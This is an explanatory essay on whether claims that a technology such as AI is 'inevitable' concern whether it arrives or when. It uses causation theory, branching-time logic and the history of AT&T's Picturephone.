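# Is a technology inevitable? Separating whether it arrives from when

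## What people mean when they call a technology inevitable

An outcome is inevitable if nothing anyone does can prevent it. Human death is the standard example. No drug, law or diet has yet spared anyone from it, but surgeons, vaccines and seat belts often delay it, and when the delay is long enough, people call it saving a life. In *Against “Saving Lives”*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2015) complains that this phrase is loose, since death is "never banished; merely postponed". John Harris, the bioethicist he is arguing against, had already granted that talk of life-saving has to mean "death-postponing".

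Engineers, investors and critics have called many technologies inevitable, and they now say the same of artificial intelligence (AI). Some mean that the technology will arrive eventually. Others mean something closer to a claim that it will arrive on a particular date. People often confuse the two claims when they talk about technology, though they readily accept that death is inevitable and its date is not. Evidence for one claim may not support the other.

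In *Identifying "when" and "whether" causation*, the psychologists Gong, Hou and colleagues (2025) distinguish causes that bring an event about or prevent it (whether-causes) from causes that only change its timing (when-causes). A when-cause that brings the event forward is a hastener, and one that pushes it back is a delayer. They note that medical treatments are mostly delayers. Murder is a hastener because, as Bennett (1987) observes in *Event-causation*, no event makes someone die who would otherwise never have died.

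That seems to prove too much, because it suggests that nothing ever causes a death. David Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, answers with the case of Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw who died on the gallows in 1880. Without the hanging, Kelly would still have died eventually, but he would have died a different death, and the hanging did cause the one he had. Lewis thinks there is no fixed answer to how much later, or how different in manner, a death must be to count as a different one, and that speakers may draw the line differently on different occasions.

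Arguments about technology have the same looseness. "Somebody, some day, builds a machine that can do any intellectual work" is a thin description, like "Kelly dies". "A private company builds it this decade, with little outside supervision" is much thicker, and could be false even if the thin one is true. Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree over whether it is inevitable, because only one of them counts a late, slow and heavily regulated arrival as the same outcome.

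### Three claims in one word

People who call a technology inevitable may be saying any of these:

1. Nothing can stop it. Whatever people choose to do, they will get it.
2. It will come eventually.
3. It will come soon.

Something can fit one of these meanings and not another. A solar eclipse due in sixty years can't be stopped, but it isn't coming soon. A telephone that goes on sale next month is coming soon, though its maker could still cancel it. Someone can also expect a technology to arrive eventually and still think that people could refuse it. Amy takes this position in *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, a newcomer's question on the internet forum LessWrong. She is convinced that human-level and superhuman AI are coming but not that they are inevitable, and she asks why people can't simply decide not to build them. One commenter grants that in theory everyone could decide this together,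 but says the hard part is getting everyone to agree and then to keep to the agreement in private. That is a reason to think refusal is unlikely. It supports a forecast that such AI will be built, but the forecast could be right even if people could have prevented it.

*On Inevitability* (2026), a blog essay against the belief that superhuman AI is bound to arrive, criticizes the slide from "eventually" to "soon." It argues that "inevitable" covers the whole future, and that almost anything will happen over so long a stretch, so a speaker can defend the claim as one about a million years from now and then act as if it were about today. The essay compares this to reasoning, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" It proposes attaching a number of years, so that "5-inevitable" means inevitable within five years. The number helps, but the premise that almost anything will happen given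 enough time is weaker, because the essay itself says humans will one day be extinct, and they will never build whatever they haven't built by then.

A dated claim, one with a deadline, can fail on a known day. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of these debates by two political scientists, recalls that the American historian Henry Adams worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended it to human thought. In 1909 he concluded that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That year has passed, and Adams was wrong. If he had said only that the line would go vertical some day, he would have made an undated claim, which says only that the outcome will occur at some time on every course events could take. The end of 2025 would not have proved that claim wrong, and neither would any later date.

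Later writers in the same line were often more certain that a technology would arrive than about how it would. Fisher and Severini credit the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge with the first published statement that a technological "singularity" is inevitable. The term means, roughly, a point past which machines have transformed human life beyond recognition. Vinge wrote in 1983 that the technical process leading there "cannot yet be predicted" and was not important. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to build superhuman machines first, because they had so much to gain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supplied a date, the mid-2040s, and called the event our "destiny". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful. He expected superintelligence if present trends continue and if it is technically feasible, and he thought both conditions likely but not guaranteed.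 Fisher and Severini treat Bostrom's position, which is a forecast, as the weak form of a shared view, and Vinge's, which is a claim of inevitability, as the strong form.

People have objected to this way of talking since at least 1998, when MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* criticized writers on the coming millennium for using an "outmoded language of inevitability" and replied that human choices govern which technologies people develop and adopt. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a similar complaint about essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman begins his story of AI when people "figured out how to melt sand" to make computer chips. The paper argues that starting so far back makes AI look as if it developed naturally from raw earth and hides the many decisions in between. That may be a fair reading of Altman's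 prose, but it doesn't show that his claims are false.

### Some neighbouring terms

An outcome is *causally necessary* at a given moment if the state of the world at that moment, together with the laws of nature, leaves no possible future without it. *Determinism* is the view that everything that happens was causally necessary all along. If determinism is true and advanced AI does arrive, then it was always going to arrive, but so was every airship line that went bankrupt. Calling AI inevitable in this sense would not distinguish it from anything else that happens. People who use the word usually mean that the technology would arrive across a very wide range of choices people might make. One can argue about that claim without taking a view on determinism.

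*Fatalism* is the view that an outcome will occur whatever anyone does, so trying to affect it is pointless. It is easy to confuse with determinism. A determinist can say that a patient recovered because her doctor treated her and that the treatment was bound to happen, whereas a fatalist about the recovery thinks she would have recovered without treatment.

*Technological determinism* can mean that technology develops along a path people cannot choose, or that technology fixes the shape of society. Only the first meaning bears on whether a technology is inevitable. An ethicist at UMass Boston, writing in ThePrint, describes the deterministic view as the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them, which leaves open whether anyone has to start. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, van de Poel (2020) compares the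 idea of technology as an autonomous force with two rival views: that people shape technology according to their values, and that technology and society develop together without either determining the other. He finds all three views in the current debate about AI.

People who say "AI is inevitable" may mean different kinds of AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of different tasks, under the deliberately loose definition that Fisher and Severini adopt. *Superintelligence* usually means AI that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because this last definition depends on AI's effects, a system could in principle meet it without being general, and a general system could fall short if few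 people had a use for it or could afford to run it. Chatbots already exist, so the dispute is over whether these other three are inevitable.

### Where the comparison with death stops

Death is certain even though its timing is not, but that example doesn't show that AI is inevitable too. A person dies without anybody working at it, whereas a machine needs people to design it, pay for it and keep it running, and in principle each of them could stop. *On Inevitability* ends by contrasting the sunrise, which is inevitable, with human action, which is not. Those who call AI inevitable can answer that collective human action is sometimes very predictable, and that an outcome which needs only one willing group among thousands may be nearly as certain as the sunrise. How many groups could do it, and whether anyone could stop them all, are factual questions whose answers differ from one technology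 to the next.

Some technologies may also never arrive because they cannot exist. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, not "merely distant or difficult", because building it would require modelling systems of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model. If this is right, then even the claim that AGI will arrive eventually is false. The argument is about general intelligence, though, so it would take a further step to conclude that no AI could have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

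### Two inferences

People rarely call a technology inevitable just to describe it. The word usually comes attached to advice, and with AI the advice has come in two opposite-looking forms:

- It is inevitable and far off, so it can wait.
- It is inevitable and near, so resistance is useless.

A healthy thirty-year-old who never gets round to writing a will is reasoning in the first way. He assumes that he knows roughly when he will die and that writing the will takes less time than he has left. A patient who refuses a treatment that would give her ten more years, because she will die anyway, is reasoning in the second way. She assumes that if she can't prevent her death, nothing else about it is worth changing. Applied to AI, "it can wait" holds only if we have a trustworthy estimate of when the technology will arrive and can prepare for it quickly. "Resistance is useless" holds only if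 resistance couldn't change the arrival date, the form the technology takes, or who controls it, or if none of these matters much.

The article in ThePrint reports that the "useless" version is a common argument across several fields. According to this argument, the time for scepticism about AI is over, people can learn to use the technology or be left out of the future, and anyone who resists it is as hopeless as the hand weavers who resisted the mechanical loom. The article calls the argument misleading. *On Inevitability* describes how the same premise affects people who would never put it so crudely. An executive concludes that his company must build the technology first and build it right, a security official that the country must win a race against China, and a safety researcher that her job is to make superintelligence go well. None of them considers the option of not building it.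 The essay cites no survey or interviews, so this is one observer's account of how these groups think. It does show that people who believe AI is near and inevitable needn't be passive, since they may work very hard on building it or making it safe, though not on preventing it.

### Why the difference matters for a decision

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant for a new technology. If others would develop it anyway, the grant is a hastener, which means its effect is to make the technology arrive sooner. If nobody else would, the grant may be a whether-cause, which means everything the technology does, good or bad, depends on it. An engineer deciding whether to join a laboratory faces the same question on a smaller scale, often in the form "if I don't do it, someone else will". That may well be true of whether the technology arrives, but someone else might develop it in a different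 year or in a different way.

A regulator or campaigner who asks only whether a treaty would "stop" a technology can overlook how long it would delay it. Chappell makes a similar complaint about "saving lives". In his example, a hospital's supply of a rare drug can save either Alice, who would live another twenty years, or both Brian and Cody, who would live another five years each. Treating Brian and Cody saves more lives, but treating Alice saves twenty years of life instead of ten, and Chappell argues that years are, to a first approximation, the thing to count. If a technology eventually arrives, a treaty that delayed it by six months and a treaty that delayed it by sixty years have both failed to stop it, but hardly anyone would think them equally worth signing.

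It can also be hard to tell whether one has prevented something or only delayed it. In their first experiment, Gong and colleagues showed 120 people short videos of aeroplanes taking off, or strawberries being picked, at a steady rate. Ten seconds in, an alarm sounded, and afterwards the viewers had to say whether something had produced extra events, prevented some, hastened some, delayed some or had no effect. When the experimenters had deleted events, 42% of answers were "prevented" and 39% were "delayed". One explanation they offer is that a delayed event might still occur after the video ends, which would make "delayed" a reasonable answer. Perception also played a role, because another 120 people who saw the same sequences laid out as a timeline identified prevention correctly 59% of the time. The experiment is far removed from technology policy, but a government that has kept a technology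 out for ten years similarly can't tell from those years alone whether it has prevented the technology or delayed it.

### Steps in judging the claim

Somebody faced with the statement that a technology is inevitable can take it in this order:

1. State the claim in full, including what would count as arrival, by what date if any, and across which courses of events it is supposed to hold.
2. Test whether anything could prevent the outcome, or whether the available causes would only move it in time.
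3. Look at the history of invention, where several people have often made the same discovery independently, and ask how much that shows about technologies nobody has built yet.
4. Put separate numbers on whether the technology ever comes and on when.
5. Where someone has called AI inevitable but far off, ask what they knew about the date and whether waiting followed from it.
6. Where someone says that AI is coming anyway, find out who would build it if others held back, and what it would take to hold them back too.
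7. If it turns out that people can change only the date, work out what that leaves them to decide, and whether the fatalist has any good argument that it leaves them nothing.

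## How to state the claim in full

People who call a technology inevitable usually leave out most of what a listener would need to check the claim. They can put it back by filling in the blanks in a sentence like this one:

*From [moment] onwards, as long as [conditions] hold, [outcome] will happen by [deadline], whatever [certain people] choose to do about it.*

1. The outcome. What has to happen, and in how much detail does the speaker describe it?
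2. The moment. Since when has it been too late to avoid?
3. The choices. Whose decisions would make no difference, and which decisions?
4. The conditions. What does the speaker assume will stay the same?
5. The deadline. By when will it happen? A speaker may leave this blank empty, but should do so on purpose.

AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and a camera, is a good case to practise on. The technology writer Kevin Kelly saw one working at the New York World's Fair in 1964, when he was a boy. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he recalls that everybody expected to have one any day. On 30 June 1970 the head of the aluminium company Alcoa and the mayor of Pittsburgh made the first commercial call on an improved model, as Knight recounts in *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020), and AT&T opened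 the service to subscribers the next day. The service peaked at about 500 paying subscribers, according to Kelly, and AT&T gave it up in the 1970s. Forty-five years after the fair, Kelly was talking to his daughter in Shanghai by video, for free, on an ordinary computer. Whether the picture phone was inevitable depends on how one fills in the blanks in the claim.

### Filling in the blanks

Kelly distinguishes between an invention existing at least once and its being widely adopted. He thinks almost every invention is inevitable in the first sense, because "some mad tinkerer" will sooner or later build whatever can be built. The German post office was already demonstrating working picture phones in 1938. But when Kelly wrote, he thought video calling had not been widely adopted and might never be. The calls were free and worked well, but even his own family seldom made them. About ten years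 later, video calling was widespread. The historian Andrew Meade McGee, in Young's *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (2020), calls FaceTime, Skype and Zoom "easily accessible", and Knight reports that millions of people make video calls on their phones every day.

"AT&T's Picturephone becomes a success" is a much more specific description, and that never happened. Any future with a successful Picturephone also has video calling, so if the Picturephone was bound to succeed, video calling was bound to arrive. The reverse doesn't follow. An investor who backed AT&T's set in 1970 because video calling had a bright future would have lost money, even though video calling did arrive. Kelly makes the same distinction when he writes that telephones were inevitable "but the iPhone isn't".

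The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) quotes a suggestion from Arthur Prior, one of the logicians who first developed the logic of branching futures. He suggested that anyone who hears that something was possible should ask, "When was it possible?" The same question is useful for claims that something was unavoidable. An artist sketched a picture phone in 1878, two years after the telephone patent, but it would be very bold to claim that video calling was already unavoidable then. The claim is easier to believe of 2010, when Apple put video calling on the iPhone 4. It is trivially true today, because video calling has already arrived and nobody can change the past. Inventions may look inevitable in hindsight partly because people judge them after they have arrived.

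Video calling survived the choices by one company and its customers that ended the Picturephone. In AT&T's own account, quoted by BizTech (2017), huge costs drove business customers away, and Pittsburgh had only five subscribed sets by July 1974. Nobody has tried to ban video calling worldwide, so we can't tell from its history whether it would have survived a ban.

Kelly writes that an inevitable technology must proceed "beyond the free choices of several billion humans". This could mean that no one person could stop it, which is true of most popular products, or that everyone together couldn't stop it, which is true of hardly any, since a product that nobody buys disappears. Claims about AI usually fall between these and concern what a large company, a government or a group of governments could prevent. Inevitability also comes in degrees, because an outcome may survive small changes but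 not large ones. This degree is called the outcome's *security*, meaning how different the world would have to be at a given time for the outcome not to occur.

The conditions held the Picturephone back. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, each set needed three pairs of wires where a voice telephone needed one, plus an amplifier every mile. A three-minute call from a public booth in 1964 cost $16 to $27. Kelly's video calls ran on computers and an internet connection that served many other purposes. So if video calling was inevitable, it was inevitable only if somebody made moving pictures cheap to send. Someone who thinks that was nearly certain can say so without weakening the claim much, but someone who thinks it was a matter of luck has to think the same of video calling.

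*Invention & Technology* reports that AT&T officials predicted 100,000 picture phone subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. At its peak the service had about 0.5% of the number predicted for 1975. Kelly suggests that the picture phone is perhaps "more inevitable over a 50-year span". He means that a later deadline is easier to meet, although strictly speaking an outcome either happens in every possible future within fifty years or it doesn't. Video calling was commonplace by the summer of 2020, fifty years after the Pittsburgh launch. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes a similar point about a traveller. It may be very hard to predict where she will be an hour after setting out, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

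### Branching time

Logicians picture the possible futures as a tree. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, a *moment* is the state of the whole world at an instant, and a *history* is one complete course that events could take. Histories share the same course up to some moment and then divide. They never rejoin, because each moment has only one past. The futures still possible at a moment are the histories that pass through it.

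Computer scientists use similar trees to check programs. There a moment is a state of the machine and a history is one run of the program. Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli, in *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, presented a language for properties that hold along one path and properties that hold along all paths. In the related *computation tree logic*, A stands for "on every path" and F for "at some time from now on". With $p$ as the outcome, this gives two formulas:

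- $AF\,p$: on every possible future, $p$ happens at some time.
- $AF^{\le n}\,p$: on every possible future, $p$ happens within $n$ steps, or $n$ years.

The formula $AF\,p$ is the undated claim, and $AF^{\le n}\,p$ is the dated one. *Parametric Quantitative Temporal Reasoning* (Emerson and Trefler, 1999) also uses "inevitably" when it puts the dated formula into English. If $AF\,p$ is true, $p$ happens in every future, but the dates may be centuries apart. $AF^{\le n}\,p$ also requires every future to meet the same deadline, $n$.

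Three of the blanks have an obvious place here: the outcome is $p$, the deadline is $n$, and the moment is the point in the tree from which one looks ahead. The other two trim the tree. Assuming that electronics will keep getting cheaper removes the branches on which they don't, and considering only what AT&T might do removes the branches on which governments ban video calls. Trimming isn't wrong in itself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view among logicians on which it makes sense to consider only the histories relevant to one's purpose. But a claim that is false of the whole tree can be true of a trimmed one, so the speaker has to say which branches are missing.

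### What follows from the definitions

A dated claim implies the undated one. If $p$ happens within ten years in every future, then it happens at some time in every future. It also happens within twenty years in every future, so a later deadline makes the claim weaker.

If a technology is inevitable, it doesn't follow that it must arrive by any particular date. Suppose a government must build a certain machine but may first wait any whole number of years. The machine gets built in every possible future, but no deadline is met in all of them, because for any deadline, the government could choose a longer wait.

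This example depends on the government having infinitely many options. If only finitely many things can happen at each step and $p$ is inevitable, then there must be a deadline by which $p$ happens in every future. If there were no such deadline, then for any number of steps, some future would go that long without $p$. Together these $p$-free stretches would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each fork, and Dénes Kőnig proved in 1927 that such a tree contains an endless path. That path would be a future in which $p$ never happens, so $p$ would not be inevitable.

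Emerson and Trefler show that for a system with a finite number of states, one never needs to check a deadline with more steps than the system has states. A system that runs longer than that without $p$ must have repeated a state. It could then repeat the same loop forever, so $p$ isn't inevitable. A traffic-light controller with twelve states that is bound to turn green will therefore do so within twelve steps, which is a useful limit for an engineer. If the world has a finite number of states, the same argument gives a deadline for every inevitable technology, but one far too long to plan around.

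A deadline can depend on something not yet known instead of being a calendar date. Emerson and Trefler use a variable in place of a number because designers often don't know a system's exact timings until late in the work. In their example, if a server always receives a request within $x$ steps, then the requester gets what it asked for within $2x$, whatever $x$ turns out to be. Similarly, one could say that video calling would be common within fifteen years of cheap home broadband. A forecaster in 1970 might have been right about that without knowing when cheap broadband would come.

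Waiting can't refute the undated claim, as the example of Henry Adams showed. The only event that could refute it is one that makes the outcome permanently impossible, such as human extinction. One can also argue against the claim now, by showing that at least one possible future lacks the outcome. That would make the claim false, but the technology could still arrive.

The dated claim is easier to refute but still hard to confirm. If the outcome happens in time, we have seen only one possible future, and it might not have happened in others. People were making video calls in 2020, but that could have been inevitable as of 1970 or could have depended partly on luck.

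An inevitable outcome stays inevitable until it happens, because every future still possible in 1980 was already possible in 1970. So if people can still prevent something in 1980, it wasn't inevitable in 1970, even if people thought it was.

A forecast is about the one future that will actually happen, which logicians call the "thin red line" through the tree of possible futures. If Jack predicts that Berkeley will be sunny tomorrow and it is, he was right, even if rain was possible. So a forecast implies neither the dated claim nor the undated one, even if the forecaster gives the outcome a probability of one. Prior favoured a reading of "will" on which it is true that an event will happen only once it is "beyond stopping". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logicians now reject this as an account of "will", partly because it erases the difference between "will be"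 and "will inevitably be". It would also make Jack's prediction false if rain was still possible when he made it, even if the day turned out sunny.

Anyone who claims that something is inevitable by 1980 is also committed to forecasting it by 1980, because the actual future is one of the possible ones. AT&T made only the forecast, and a cautious one. In NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*, the company says that "with perhaps one million sets in use" the service "may be" a billion-dollar business by 1980. Anyone who had called this outcome inevitable would also have been wrong, because it didn't happen by then.

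### Preventable or not, soon or late

Whether people can prevent an outcome and whether it is close are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Soon | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prevent it | Tomorrow's sunrise | The end of the human species, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy |
| Somebody can prevent it | The Picturephone's launch in Pittsburgh, as seen from early June 1970 | A nuclear power station planned for the 2050s |

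The examples in the top row come from *On Inevitability*, which also cites nuclear power as a valuable technology that societies have given up through regulation. Its phrase "effectively illegal everywhere" goes too far, since many countries run reactors, but governments can and do refuse to let them be built.

People who call AI inevitable put it in the top row, on the left if they think it is near and on the right if they think it is distant. A research breakthrough is a reason to move a technology from right to left, but not by itself a reason to move it from the bottom row to the top. The two questions are somewhat connected, because people who want to stop a technology have fewer chances to do so when little time is left. But anyone who calls it inevitable for that reason is claiming that preventing it would take longer than the time available, and that claim needs its own evidence.

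### Borretti's "n-inevitable"

Fernando Borretti's *On Inevitability* (August 2026) introduces the term "n-inevitable", which specifies the deadline but not the other parts of the claim. His example is that "AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI is 10-inevitable", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Counting from publication, these deadlines fall in August 2031 and August 2036. If AGI is 5-inevitable now, in a year it must either exist or be 4-inevitable. Someone who calls it 5-inevitable every year is making a new claim each time and may not notice when the first one fails, so it is safer to write down the date.

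Borretti thinks both halves of the sample claim are false, mainly because so few companies can do the work. Before agreeing or disagreeing, a reader would want to know which choices supposedly wouldn't change the outcome. Someone could easily believe that AGI will arrive within five years even if one leading company drops out, but doubt that it would if the American and Chinese governments both banned it.

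He also objects to people who infer from historical trends that superintelligence is humanity's destiny. He says the same trends would support other futures, such as one in which people upload their minds to computers, and that these futures exclude one another. The logic is correct, because if two outcomes can't both happen, at most one can be inevitable. But superintelligence and mind uploading could presumably both happen, so the objection works only against a more detailed destiny in which one takes the place of the other.

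Adding a number of years to the claim fixes only part of the fallacy he names, that we "might as well" do today what will happen eventually. A woman of forty is certain to die within a hundred years. That claim has a date, but it gives her no reason to die today. The argument also needs the premise that having the outcome early is no worse than having it late. Sometimes this is true. A man with a rotten tooth that has to come out may as well see the dentist today, because waiting hurts and gains him nothing. Somebody who wants to build superintelligence now because it will come anyway would have to show that the premise holds for superintelligence too.

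### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Some claims of inevitability state the condition they depend on. The best known is Bostrom's *Technological Completion Conjecture*. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

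Bostrom sets no deadline. The outcome he predicts is broad, a capability rather than a particular machine, and he claims people will reach it whatever they choose to research in the short term. He allows that funding one field over another may bring some capabilities sooner, but he thinks people will eventually obtain the neglected ones too. They may reach them by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy "that even a tiny effort will succeed". He doesn't claim that history had to go the way it did. He thinks his view is compatible with an Industrial Revolution at another time and place, or with no Industrial Revolution and only a slow trickle of inventions.

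The conjecture depends heavily on the condition that development continues. Because there is no deadline, development has to continue for as long as the hardest capability takes, which might be thousands of years. If it stops after three hundred years, the conjecture does not imply that we would ever reach a capability that would have taken four hundred. Extinction would stop development, and so might a collapse from which civilization never recovered. Bostrom notes that someone could accept the conjecture and still believe that development will stop before the work is complete. That person would have no reason to think that any particular capability is inevitable.

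The conjecture could also be false, and Bostrom gives two ways this could happen. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in general. A lasting ban on one technology would be an example of the second. Banning one line of research doesn't stop science as a whole, so the conjecture's condition still holds, and the conjecture implies that the ban will eventually fail or that people will get the same capability another way. Someone who campaigns for a permanent ban therefore has to reject the conjecture. Quoting it doesn't refute her, because whether such a ban could last is the point in dispute.

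Bostrom adds that even if the conjecture is true, obtaining a capability doesn't imply that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. AT&T had working picture phones in 1964, but hardly anyone made video calls for more than forty years afterward.

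## How to test whether an outcome can be prevented or only moved

People who say that a technology is inevitable but that we can delay it must mean that it would still arrive if people made very different choices, although it might arrive in a different year. They can't be relying on determinism, because if everything that happens was causally necessary all along, then so was the date on which it happened. Suppose lightning sets a forest on fire at noon on 12 June. If determinism is true, the state of the world a thousand years earlier already guaranteed both the fire and its exact timing.

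*Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty 2006) gives an example of such an outcome. A marble released anywhere inside the lip of a bowl settles at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started. The time it takes to settle can still depend on the starting point. If the bowl is turned over and the marble is balanced on top, the same laws of physics apply, but a tiny push determines where on the table the marble ends up. Determinism could be true in both cases, but only the marble inside the bowl would end up in the same place after almost any push.

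### Luck and dependence

Beatty uses the marble to explain a debate about evolution. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and he expected a radically different result. Beatty finds two ideas in this. One is that evolution is unpredictable, because the same ancestors in the same environment could lead to different outcomes. Most of the strange animals of the Cambrian period died out, and Gould thought chance might have decided which ones survived. If so, *Pikaia*, a possible ancestor of all vertebrates, could easily have died out too. The other idea is that outcomes depend on what came before them. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales still have the remains of a pelvis because their ancestors walked on four legs.

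An outcome can depend on its past and still be predictable. The marble on the upturned bowl ends up somewhere else after a different push, but someone who knew the push exactly could work out where. Beatty's later essay *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required* paraphrases the meteorologist Edward Lorenz as saying that the present determines the future, but the approximate present does not approximately determine it.

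Anyone who calls a technology inevitable is claiming that it would arrive every time if history ran again from the same point, and that it would also arrive from many other starting points. Opponents can deny either claim, but a regulator can influence the outcome only if it depends on the starting point. If the technology's arrival were pure luck, it wouldn't be inevitable, but nobody could do anything about it.

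As with the Picturephone, the answer depends on how one describes the outcome. Beatty discusses a study by Jonathan Losos and his colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Each island has a short-legged lizard that creeps along twigs and a longer-legged one that runs on tree trunks and the ground, but no species lives on more than one of the islands. So "a lizard suited to twigs" looks like a robust outcome, but any particular species of twig lizard does not.

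Philosophers similarly argue about whether the results of successful science were inevitable. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, applies Beatty's distinction to this debate. Even people who think the results were inevitable accept that scientists could have reached them differently. If the Cold War had lasted a little longer and Congress had been keener on basic research, the United States might have finished a giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider. Physicists might then have found the Higgs boson earlier, and in America instead of Europe. Martin calls this kind of contingency trivial because it affects how scientists reach a result and is no evidence about whether the result was inevitable.

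Timing may be trivial to a philosopher who wants to know whether physics could have had different laws, but it matters to a government that wants to know which country will have a new weapon first. The debate about physics also differs from the one about technology because the Higgs boson exists whether or not anybody looks for it, while a machine doesn't exist until somebody builds it.

Martin also passes on the philosopher Ian Hacking's warning that you can make any scientific result look inevitable by assuming that other scientists would ask the same questions, use the same instruments and start from the same assumptions. Calling the result inevitable then means only that identical investigations produce identical results. The claim "AI is inevitable as long as rich companies keep trying to build it and governments let them" is nearly empty in the same way.

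### Does the date belong to the event?

Whether a policy prevented an outcome or delayed it depends partly on what one counts as the same outcome. In an example from Bennett that philosophers still use, heavy rain falls on a forest in April. There are thunderstorms in May, but the wood is too wet to burn. In June lightning strikes again and the forest burns. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. So the rain prevented a fire in May but only delayed the burning of the forest.

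David Lewis called an event *fragile* if it could not have happened at a different time or in a different manner, and *robust* if it could have. On his view, when a forest burns in June, several events take place in the same spot, and they differ only in how much of the detail is essential to them. One is a fire that had to happen in June and start from a particular old tree. Another is the burning of that forest, which might have happened in May or July. People usually have the robust event in mind. Lewis once postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it because he wanted that same event to take place, though the delay must have changed the discussion a good deal.

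Whether a law prevents an outcome or only delays it can depend on whether the outcome includes a date. Suppose a country bans flying taxis for five years, so companies start selling rides in 2035 instead of 2030. The ban prevented companies from selling rides in 2030, but it only delayed the arrival of flying taxis. A minister who says the ban prevented something and a critic who says it only delayed something may agree about everything that happened.

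The minister and the critic could avoid their quarrel by using "rather than" to name the alternatives they are comparing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes theories on which a cause always brings about one thing rather than another. Jonathan Schaffer's version also requires an alternative to the cause. On this view, a ban rather than no ban made sales start in 2035 rather than 2030, but it did not make them start in 2035 rather than never. The minister and the critic can accept both claims and disagree only about whether the five-year delay was worthwhile.

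It also matters what the policy is compared with. *The Non-occurrence of Events*, a 2016 paper on what it takes for an event not to happen, points out that Socrates would still have died if he had drunk slightly less hemlock. We still say the hemlock killed him, because the right comparison is with his not drinking it at all. Similarly, almost any treaty would look useless if compared with one that differed by a single clause.

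The effect needs the opposite treatment. According to *The Non-occurrence of Events*, it is enough for the cause to change one of the effect's essential features, and context decides which features are essential. Not every feature can be essential, because then nearly everything in the past would count as a cause. Even the gravity of a distant star makes a minute difference to how a bottle breaks. If every detail of the first flying taxi were essential, anyone who persuaded the company to paint it a different colour would have prevented it.

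### Why the lightning caused the fire and the rain didn't

Now suppose April was dry. Lightning strikes in May and the forest burns. It strikes again in June, and would have started a fire then if the trees had still been standing. Most people would say the May lightning caused the fire, although it only made the forest burn a month earlier. Hardly anybody would say the April rain caused the June fire in the other story, although the rain also changed the date by a month.

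Bennett thinks this difference is part of what "cause" means. To cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time rather than later or never. He imagines falling on a lamp at midnight and breaking it. Even if nothing he could have done would have kept the lamp intact for another year, his fall still caused its destruction. So a person can cause an outcome that was inevitable by a certain date whatever they did.

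Bennett considers the objection that it is true, but misleading, to say that something that delays an event causes it. For example, a nurse's treatment might delay a patient's stroke by a month. Perhaps the only reason we don't like to say that she caused the stroke is that this suggests she did something bad. Bennett replies that it would suggest this only if "caused" already meant that she had brought the stroke forward.

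Penelope Mackie asked why hastening an event should count as causing it when delaying it does not. Schaffer answers that there is no deep difference. We see ourselves as able to step in and change the course of events. A hastener removes chances to do so while a delayer creates them, and we care more about losing chances because the loss is final.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the usual judgement is sometimes reversed. Two cases that go back to Mackie show this:

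- Suzy plans to visit Greece in October. A change in the teaching timetable makes that impossible, so she goes in September. The change made her trip earlier, but it didn't cause the trip. She went in spite of it.
- A snake bites Billy and a hospital gives him an antidote. Twelve hours after the bite he dies from a reaction to the antidote. Without it, the poison would have killed him after two hours. The antidote delayed his death and also caused it.

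If people called hasteners causes just because they close off opportunities, they should also call the timetable change a cause of Suzy's trip. Schaffer is still right that a delay leaves more time to intervene, and someone trying to stop a technology may badly want that time, however "cause" is defined.

### Security

A more recent theory explains all of these cases by asking how easily the event could have failed to happen. Take some time $t$ before an event $E$. Compare the state of the world at $t$ with other states it might have been in, under the same laws of nature, that would not have led to $E$. The security of $E$ at $t$ is the distance to the nearest of these:

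$$\text{security}_t(E) = \min_{w \,\in\, \text{worlds without } E} d_t(@, w)$$

Here $@$ is the actual world, and $d_t(@, w)$ is how much the actual world and $w$ differ at time $t$.

A footballer scores from a free kick in a match. If she had hit the ball slightly differently, or if a defender had taken half a step, she would have missed, so the goal had low security at the moment she kicked. In training, she rolls the ball into the middle of an empty net. Things would have had to be very different for her to miss, so that goal had high security. The definition of security assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic, so both goals were causally necessary, but they differ in how close she came to missing.

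An event typically becomes more secure as it gets nearer. Long before a forest fire, some small change would have prevented it, but once the flames have reached the second row of trees, saving the forest would take a much larger one. An event is also less secure the more details one treats as essential to it. Security is not a probability. One can say that an event is more secure than another, or more secure than it was last year, but nobody has found a unit for measuring security.

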